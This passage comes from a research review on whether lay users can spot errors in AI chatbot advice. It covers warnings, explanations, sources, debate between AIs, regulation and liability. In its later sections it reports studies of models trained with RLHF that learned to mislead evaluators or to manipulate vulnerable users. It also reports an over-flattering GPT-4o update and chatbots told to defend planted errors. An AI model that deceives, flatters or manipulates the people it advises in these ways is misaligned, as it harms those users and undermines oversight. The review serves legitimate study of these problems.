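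The lessons also made predictions worse on some topics. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. The study had no untaught comparison group, and everyone saw the same questions twice, so practice may explain some of the gain. The participants were language-technology doctoral students and their friends, who are not typical lay users.

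People who know when to doubt a model may still not know the right answer. Stringham and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to teach people when to doubt a language model, by Mozannar and colleagues in 2023, did not make them any more accurate on similar questions when they had the model's help.

As models improve, users may have fewer error patterns to learn. Stringham and colleagues looked for school maths skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time, excluding one skill as an outlier. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would be unprepared for almost nine in ten of its errors.

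### When errors become rare

Better models also make fewer errors, which may make people worse at catching those that remain. Psychologists have found that in visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in X-rayed luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the "prevalence effect").

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data. As targets became more common, people missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. In one version of the task, they missed more than half of targets when only 10% of items were targets. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in that case, because most people made the same mistake.

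When people raise their threshold for suspicion, they miss more wrong answers but doubt fewer correct ones. Someone who has read 50 sound answers in a row may need a much stronger reason to doubt the next one.

It is unclear whether any study has kept an AI advisor's errors the same and changed only how often they appear, to test whether this affects how well people notice them. Anthis and colleagues varied the error rate but measured bids, not whether people noticed errors. The closest result is that 67% of students accepted an advisor's first mistake after it had given four correct answers, but four answers is a very short record.

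In most experiments on noticing errors, the advice is wrong far more often than a good chatbot's. In Denecke and Gabarron's health survey, for example, a third of the replies were wrong. If the prevalence effect applies to AI advice, people using a chatbot that is nearly always right will catch a smaller share of its errors than participants in these experiments did.

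## Which warnings, tools and habits help users catch errors?

The most promising aids give people something to compare an AI's answer with, such as a genuine source or a second AI that argues the opposite case. General disclaimers do very little. Several other aids make people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, so they rely on the AI too little instead of too much. An aid helps users catch errors only if it increases the share of wrong answers they doubt by more than the share of right answers they doubt.

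### General disclaimers

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each case. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that always argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

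The trial is less conclusive than its title suggests. Students mostly ignored the advice even without a warning, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, and the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Because neither diagnosis was wrong, the trial can't measure how often students catch wrong advice.

A much larger experiment measured people's opinions of a chatbot separately from the effect its advice had on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner above the chat.

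In an experiment on chatbot flattery about personal conflicts, a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But it did not reliably make people more willing to make amends or less sure that they had been in the right, though a small effect on how sure they were remains possible. These results may not apply to errors such as a wrong dose or deadline.

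*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two reasons why disclaimers have so little effect. Some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one became more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. People used to AI products may also stop noticing a disclaimer that always appears in the same place.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran a better test of the trade-off by giving 400 participants both good and bad advice. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then answered again after seeing GPT-4o's advice, which for some came with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it.

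The disclaimer helped people decide when to follow the advice on the logic questions, but not on the jar task. This was the most favourable result for a disclaimer among these experiments. In Denecke and Gabarron's health survey, disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion.

### Warnings tied to a particular answer

Warnings and hedges help people find errors only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on correct ones, for example when an advisor's wording matches the model's own confidence.

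Another method highlights words to which the model gave a low probability. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting reduced overreliance when people searched for information. In their own experiment, it had the least effect of the three aids they tested, and people liked the advice less. They point out that the highlighting reflects uncertainty about words, which users can easily mistake for uncertainty about meaning. For example, a model might give "begin with" a low probability because "start on" would fit equally well, but give a high probability to the wrong dose that follows.

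*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling users where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, although people can apply such lessons to the wrong questions.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation should help users catch errors because it gives them reasoning to inspect. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that people had written to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of help, which was either Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or the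 passages and the explanation together.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. In the table, a hit is a correct judgement on a claim that ChatGPT got wrong, and a false alarm is a wrong judgement on a claim that ChatGPT got right. These definitions let us compare the groups who saw the verdict with those who never did.

| What people saw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
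| Claim only | 49% | 39% | 0.3 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 13% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 56% | 27% | 0.8 |
| Passages and explanation | 43% | 13% | 1.0 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were less accurate than people who had no help. Its explanations still raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%, because it was usually right. People who read passages instead of explanations were about as accurate overall (73%), and they did no worse than people without help when ChatGPT was wrong.

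Showing both sides hardly changed how well people could tell ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from its correct ones (d′). It raised the hit rate from 35% to 56% but also doubled the false-alarm rate. In a set of 100 claims where ChatGPT got 22 wrong, people would catch about five more errors but also reject about 11 more correct verdicts.

Part of the trouble was that ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT's argument against the claim gave his true rank, fifth, but its argument in favour repeated that he was third. A reader who doesn't follow baseball has no way to tell which argument is right. With only 16 people in each group, small differences in the table mean little.

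A larger experiment confirmed that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

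| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.1 |

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a trial run, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the low scores.

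Explanations made people less likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The drop was larger for right answers, but that difference could be due to chance. Explanations also made people more confident and much less inclined to ask a follow-up question. When answers came without sources, 65% of people who saw a wrong answer with no explanation had a further question, compared with 28% of those who saw a wrong answer with an explanation.

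### Sources and contradictions

Sources shown without an explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People rejected 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 6 points fewer of the right ones. Adding an explanation removed most of the gain on wrong answers.

People who opened the sources benefited most.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
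| No sources available | 20% | 27% |
| Sources available but not opened | 24% | 25% |
| At least one source opened | 37% | 18% |

People chose whether to open a source, so those who did may already have been more careful. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after opening one. Some may have opened a page without finding the relevant line.

These sources were also better than many that users see, because all were real and relevant and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Several participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

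Contradictions in the explanations also helped people notice wrong answers. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones.

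The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, which may have been easier. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. Still, the experiment by Si and colleagues also suggests that contradictions help people notice errors. When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave (41%) was that it contradicted itself.

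An explanation can expose an error if it contains a visible contradiction and the reader compares its parts. About 70% of people accepted the self-contradictory answers, although spotting the problem took no specialist knowledge. A better model will probably contradict itself less often, so its remaining mistakes will come with consistent explanations.

### Answering first

People who form their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this method and others that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, using decisions about nutrition. The methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which makes those designs awkward for a company to adopt.

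Answering before consulting an AI advisor doesn't protect people who then abandon their answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In each of 448 sessions, a participant gave an answer, questioned a single GPT-4o advisor over three rounds and answered again. The researchers assigned the advisor's position at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

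Participants' first answers conflicted with 61% of the wrong advice and 38% of the right advice. After the conversation, they rejected 37% of the wrong advice and 16% of the right advice. The advisor made people more likely to agree with it but barely changed how well they told good advice from bad (d′ went from about 0.6 to about 0.7), much as the chatbot did in the experiment with two investment funds. About half of the participants who started with the right answer and got wrong advice abandoned their answer.

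Bo and colleagues tried to keep people thinking after they had answered. Their "implicit answer" gave the AI's reasoning but left users to work out which answer it supported. This helped people stick to their own judgement when they should have, but they took significantly longer. Like the other aids, it made them less likely to use good advice. Everyone in the experiment gave their own answer first, so the results can't show how much that step contributed.

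A user's first guess may be most useful for deciding which answers to check. Suppose an advisor is wrong 10% of the time, and a user's guesses conflict with its answers at the rates above. A user who verified only the conflicting answers would check about 40% of all answers, including 61% of the wrong ones. Checking the same number at random would include 40% of the wrong ones.

### A second AI that argues back

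Researchers first proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. A lay user is in a similar position. A typical debate works as follows:

1. The researchers take a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and assign each answer to a copy of the same AI model.
2. Both copies write an opening argument at the same time, so neither can respond to the other yet.
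3. In the next rounds, each copy reads the arguments so far, defends its own answer and attacks the other.
4. A judge who lacks the relevant knowledge reads the exchange and picks an answer. In some versions, the judge can also ask questions between rounds.

A lie may be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can expose it. The judge only has to recognise the flaw after the opponent points it out.

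Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but the judges could not. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help.

These judges had advantages that ordinary users lack. The researchers trained 30 people and kept the best 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their choices. A tool also checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, so judges had some facts they could rely on. Patients have no such tool when two chatbots disagree about a drug.

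Rahman's experiment tested debate in a setting closer to real disputes. In another 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued about the COVID-19 claims, using reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas with the single advisor it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. If one debater counts as the advisor and the other as its critic, judges rejected the advisor 70% of the time when it was wrong and 30% of the time when it was right. Their d′ rose from about 0.7 before the debate to about 1.1 after it, so debate improved their judgement and didn't just make them more suspicious.

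On obscure scientific topics, judges improved more but still ended up less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and recruited 507 people across five experiments. Each person judged one debate, on a subject such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. Among people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI advisor, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

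Despite its large gain, the debate group's final score may have been no better than guessing, which would score 50%. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 people, too few to rule this out. Much of the improvement may have come from making people less confident in a mistaken belief.

When the researchers pooled several people's votes and gave confident voters more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help. Someone consulting an AI alone has no one to pool votes with, but their confident judgements may still be more reliable than their hesitant ones. After a debate, 75% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right, compared with 61% of all judgements.

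Debate also assumes that one of two answers is right, but a user with a vague symptom or a family dispute does not have two such answers to offer. Asking a second chatbot to criticise the first is easier, but these experiments did not test that, and a critic with no assigned side may agree with the first chatbot.

### Do users verify at all?

Most of these aids work only if people use them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time sources were available. Overall, people opened sources for about 26% of the answers that had them. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud opened sources for 64% of such answers. Being watched may have made them more careful, so laboratory figures could overstate how often people check at home.

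In their review, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, which roughly mean doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. They add that people can check an answer without finding the error. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. So when an aid fails, researchers often can't tell whether people had no doubts, didn't check or checked badly.

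In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 20 false travel details, and measured how much those errors affected participants' final work.

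People who relied less on the chatbot's wrong answers often read the task carefully before turning to it, and edited what they pasted. In the travel task, people who relied heavily on the wrong answers pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, compared with one to three times for those who relied on them less.

Liu and colleagues state that they don't yet have enough data to predict overreliance from this link. Some of the link is also built into the measure, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph copies its errors too. The 15-minute limit may have led people to paste more than they otherwise would.

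Users who doubt an advisor's answer do not verify it by asking the advisor to defend it. In the survival task, nine participants who relied heavily on the chatbot paused, apparently hesitating, and then asked it more questions. One objected that there was no air on the moon. The researchers had told the chatbot to stick to its errors and justify them, and one participant who argued with it reported that "it convinced me".

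### What checking costs

Si's participants spent about 2.5 minutes per claim reading the Wikipedia passages, compared with one minute reading ChatGPT's explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

These minutes add up when errors are rare. Suppose an advisor gets 5 of 100 answers wrong, and a user reads source passages for every answer instead of the AI's explanation. At the rates Si and colleagues found, the user would spend an extra two and a half hours, catch about one more error and wrongly reject about eight more correct answers. Those claims were unusually hard to check, so looking up a filing deadline should go better. Even so, checking everything is a poor use of time for most people. It is reasonable to skip checking a recipe, and it makes more sense to check the answers that would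 do the most harm if wrong.

Consulting another AI is cheaper, but its agreement may be weak evidence that the first answer is right. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If the second repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, that falls to about 93%, little better than asking one chatbot. A web search can have the same weakness, because some search engines put an AI-written summary above the links, and a user who reads only the summary is consulting a second AI, perhaps without realising it.

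The table compares the aids by their effects on wrong and right advice.

| Aid | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Usually little change | Usually little change, though few studies measured it | Moderate; it helped on one of two tasks in the best test |
| Highlighting uncertain words | People follow it somewhat less | People follow it somewhat less | Mixed |
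| Wording matched to the model's confidence | People believe it less | People believe it more | Moderate; mostly a reanalysis of existing answers |
| Explanation | People accept it more | People accept it more | Strong; two experiments agree |
| One AI arguing both sides | People reject it more | People reject it more | Weak; 16 people per group and an old model |
| Genuine, relevant sources | People reject it more, especially if they open them | People accept it more | Fairly strong for the sources, weaker for opening them |
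| Visible contradiction | People reject it more | Unknown | Moderate; researchers did not assign contradictions at random |
| Answering first | People follow it less, but many still give up a correct answer | People may lose some good advice | Limited for chatbots |
| Debate between two AIs | People choose the wrong answer less | People choose the right answer more | Moderate; largest gain with trained judges and checked quotations |
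| Questioning the same chatbot again | Some doubters accept it anyway | Unknown | Weak; nine people and a chatbot told to persist |

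## Can users serve as the safety check on AI advice?

Users can serve as only a partial safety check on AI advice. They can ignore an AI advisor's answer, but lay users often can't tell which answers to ignore, and their doubts are of little use unless they can check them against a better source. AI companies' terms nevertheless rely on users to catch errors in the advice before it causes harm.

### Who is supposed to check

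Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, ChatGPT users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it. They use it at their "sole risk" and should not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of US$100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. If someone on the free version lost a $20,000 legal claim by following ChatGPT's advice, they could recover at most $100 from OpenAI. The limit applies only as far as local law allows, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.

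ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", also makes users responsible for checking, and it leaves them to decide which information is important. A dismissed worker who has never heard of a time limit for claims has no reason to check for one.

OpenAI's policies forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaves, so ChatGPT could still answer legal and medical questions, even though users were not supposed to rely on it alone for tailored advice. Bloomberg Government reports that it is unclear whether such terms would work as a legal defence.

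The duty to check AI advice is much the same for lay users as for professionals. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for health organisations, must always verify its information and exercise independent professional judgement. Lay users of ordinary ChatGPT are also expected to check its answers, but they have no professional judgement to rely on.

A company can write such terms without believing that users are good at finding errors. The terms determine who bears a loss, which can be someone who had no way of preventing it, so they are not evidence that anyone has prevented losses.

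### What regulators expect of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets much higher standards for human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, score credit or sort emergency patients. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do
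- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system (the "deployer" in the Act) must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

None of this covers a person asking a chatbot about a rash. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "deployer" to exclude anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". An ordinary chatbot also usually isn't high-risk, because that classification depends mostly on the purpose its provider intends. The Act therefore gives private users neither an overseer's duties nor the training and support that go with them.

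These rules do not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also weakened organisations' duty to teach people about AI, which did not cover customers before or after the change. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now they only have to take measures to support AI literacy.

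In the United States, whether medical software escapes regulation can depend on who reads its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but the law exempts some software that supports decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

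1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the software works, what data it uses and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because even a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review its reasoning.

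Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers does not qualify for the exemption. The law thus accepts a professional's review as a safeguard but not a patient's. Patients get less protection than this suggests, because the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some software it considers low-risk, and a general chatbot may fall outside those rules if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

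Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to firms that use AI. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority said investment firms must still act in their clients' best interests when they use AI, and that their management remains responsible for the decisions. A month later FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. A general chatbot outside a regulated firm's service usually comes with no such duties. In 2025 the European authority warned consumers about relying on such tools for investing, which again leaves the checking to the user.

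### Oversight on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and by shifting blame for errors from the agencies and vendors responsible for the algorithms to the people overseeing them.

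Keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. The EU's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The trial in Pakistan also gives reason for doubt, since its doctors did worse with faulty advice even after a course on judging AI output critically.

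Green was writing about officials who make decisions about other people. Chatbot users choose to ask for advice and mostly make decisions about their own lives, so it is fairer to leave some of the risk with them. But his point about blame still applies, because when an AI advisor is wrong, its provider can say the user agreed to check.

### Four things an overseer needs

To work as a safety check, a person needs enough knowledge to suspect an error, time to look into it, a way to verify the answer, and the power to act on what they find. The European and American rules set out much the same conditions.

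Lay users' main weakness as a safety check is their lack of knowledge. They can notice a contradiction, an impossible date or a promise of risk-free profit, but usually not a wrong dose or a missing deadline. Even doctors without specialist training in reading X-rays were poor at telling correct X-ray advice from incorrect advice.

Lay users often have enough time to check an AI's advice. Someone choosing a pension fund can take a month, far longer than a busy doctor can spend on one case, although someone with chest pain has only minutes. But many people don't use the time. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, for example, never opened a source.

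Whether users can verify an answer depends on the question and their circumstances. Anyone can look up a court case or ask a pharmacist about a dose. But a user may need a doctor or a lawyer to check whether advice suits their whole situation, and some people ask a chatbot because they can't afford a professional or can't get an appointment.

Lay users have the most power over their own decisions. A hospital employee who overrides a system may have to justify it to a manager, while a private user can just ignore the advice. But lay users can't correct the model for the next person, undo an operation, or revive a claim after the deadline.

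An overseer needs all four. The Aldi worker had the power to withdraw his claim, time to reconsider and a correction from an official, but he may not have known enough to see that the official was right.

### What a user's doubt is worth

Suppose a user flags 58% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones, roughly the averages in Denecke and Gabarron's health survey. How much their doubts are worth depends on how often the AI advisor is wrong. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are justified is

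pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

The table applies this formula to 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are justified | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 174 | 98 | 64% | 17% |
| 5% | 29 | 133 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 12 | 137 | 8% | 1% |

The user is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in every row. A flag always multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about four (58 divided by 14), which still leaves them low if errors are rare. Most of this user's flags are false alarms unless at least 19% of the advisor's answers are wrong.

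How the user handles flagged answers matters more. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the user accepts 838, of which 817 are right, and flags the other 162. If they replace the flagged answers with their own, which are right 60% of the time, they get another 97 right. Their overall accuracy is then about 91%, lower than the 95% they would get by accepting every answer. If they instead use answers from a source that is right 99% of the time, their overall accuracy is about 98%.

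Both results assume that the replacement answer is equally likely to be right whether the advisor was right or wrong. This assumption is often unrealistic, and the other rows in this table show how much it affects the results.

| What the user does | Right answers out of 1,000 | Answers checked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 950 | 0 |
| Replaces flagged answers with their own (60% right) | 914 | 0 |
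| Does the same, but flags answers only when they disagree with their own | 846 at most | 0 |
| Takes flagged answers to a source that is right 99% of the time | 977 | 162 |
| Does the same, but the source is right on only 60% of the advisor's mistakes | 966 | 162 |
| Takes every answer to a source that is right 99% of the time | 990 | 1,000 |

People often doubt an answer because they have a different one in mind. If a question has only one right answer and the advisor has given it, the user's different answer must be wrong. If this user replaces every answer they flag with their own, they turn 133 right answers into wrong ones and correct at most the 29 mistakes they caught.

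A source that shares the advisor's mistakes, as a second chatbot may, is less useful too.

The calculations also hold the user's hit and false-alarm rates constant as the advisor improves, but the hit rate could well fall as errors become rarer.

Flags can be worth following up even when most are false alarms. At a 5% error rate, the user checks between five and six flagged answers for each error caught, which is well worth the effort if the error is a wrong drug dose.

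### The case for deferring

For a user with no better source, these figures favour following the AI advisor. In the example, even the answers the user flags are right 82% of the time (133 of 162). Replacing them with the user's own answers makes things worse unless the user is right more often than that. Patients take antibiotics their doctors prescribe without reading the clinical trials for the same reason, and few people would call that careless.

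In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argued that when someone is more likely than you to get the truth, their judgement should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Jennifer Lackey objected that a person who defers this completely has no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. Lay users sometimes notice outrageous errors, such as the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, so complete deference would waste that ability.

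The case for deference also assumes users know how reliable the advisor is on their particular question. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only half the time on a recently amended law, and few users could tell.

Users who accept everything an AI advisor says catch none of its errors, so safety depends entirely on the advisor. Following a reliable chatbot may be good advice, but if users do so without question, its provider can't also count them as a safeguard against its mistakes. Widespread deference also means that many people make the same mistakes. An error in a popular model can affect everyone who asks it about the subject, whereas a doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients.

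### Users as teachers

Users can also influence future advice, because developers train chatbots on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's terms let it use people's feedback on its services without restriction.

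Training a model on users' approval works well if people approve of right answers more often than wrong ones, but not if they mainly approve of convincing ones. In the experiment on GPT-3's medical answers, lay readers judged the low-accuracy AI answers valid more often than they did the doctors' answers. A model trained on those judgements would learn to favour the low-accuracy answers over the doctors'.

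Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Paid evaluators had a few minutes to judge whether models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The models were small and are now very old.

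Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that a model trained on simulated users' approval could learn to manipulate the few users who were vulnerable to it, while behaving normally with everyone else. A milder problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had helped weaken the signal that limited flattery. Developers also train models on problems that a computer can mark and on criteria written by experts, which makes the models less dependent on lay approval.

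Ratings may still help find errors, because many weak judgements can add up to a strong one. Suppose 25 people independently read the same answer, each with a 58% chance of flagging it if it is wrong and a 14% chance if it is right. A company that reviewed every answer with at least nine flags would catch 99% of the wrong answers and review only about 0.5% of the right ones.

Pooling users' flags works only for errors that a fair share of users can see. When GPT-3's answers were low in accuracy, only 13% of readers judged them invalid, so the nine-flag rule would rarely catch such answers. Pooling doesn't help when nearly everyone lacks the same piece of knowledge. Chatbot answers also differ from user to user, so a company would have to group similar ones before counting flags.

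### Safeguards that don't depend on the user

A developer can test a chatbot before release on thousands of questions that experts have answered. Such tests can reveal errors that almost no user would notice, such as a missing time limit or an outdated rule. But rare errors take a lot of testing to find. If a chatbot makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent questions, the tester can be only about 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below one in 1,000.

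Good results on test questions may not carry over to real conversations. In the study by Bean and colleagues, models given full case descriptions did much better than people using the same models. Developers therefore need to test models together with lay users.

Green proposes something similar for governments. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could review both. A company that relies on its users to catch errors could likewise publish the users' hit and false-alarm rates.

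In professional review, someone more knowledgeable than the lay user checks the AI's advice before the user sees it. California law encourages this for messages to patients. According to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an AI-generated message containing clinical information must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human provider, unless a licensed professional has read and approved it. The disclaimer is probably a poor substitute for review, since such warnings do little, but the contact details give the patient a way to verify the message.

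Having professionals review every answer would cost too much for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and professionals miss errors too, as the radiologists in Gaube's experiment did. Review makes more sense for a small number of high-risk answers, as long as reviewers form their own view before reading the AI's.

Incident reporting can help developers fix errors that have already caused harm. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. These include death and serious harm to health or property. Private users have no such duty, and could report only the errors they noticed.

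Doctors, courts and advice centres are often better placed than users to report AI errors, because they see people after the advice has gone wrong. The man who took sodium bromide found out what had happened to him only after he reached a hospital. Court rulings on invented citations are already a kind of public incident record. These reports would still miss harm that never reaches a professional, such as a pension that is smaller than it should have been.

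Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent errors that users can't see. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that providers should bear some of the legal responsibility for what their models write. They point out that if only users were responsible, a person who asked a model a question would be liable if it defamed a public figure in reply, which is absurd.

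A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of the "user should have checked" argument in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The case concerned a company's chatbot describing that company's policy, so the ruling may not help someone who gets bad medical advice from a general chatbot. Sadeddine and colleagues expect judges to consider what quality users could reasonably expect, which might be lower for a free service than for one run by a bank.

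Sadeddine and colleagues think the best long-term solution to overreliance is to teach users that answers may be wrong and that they should verify sources. Teaching people to verify could help, but knowing that chatbots make mistakes has not made people noticeably better at finding those mistakes.

Liability also has weaknesses. A user must discover that the advice was wrong and prove that it caused the loss, which is especially difficult when the error is hard to notice. Companies might also respond by hedging everything or refusing to answer. That would avoid some harm, but it would take useful help away from people like the student who won his claim over a broken electricity meter.
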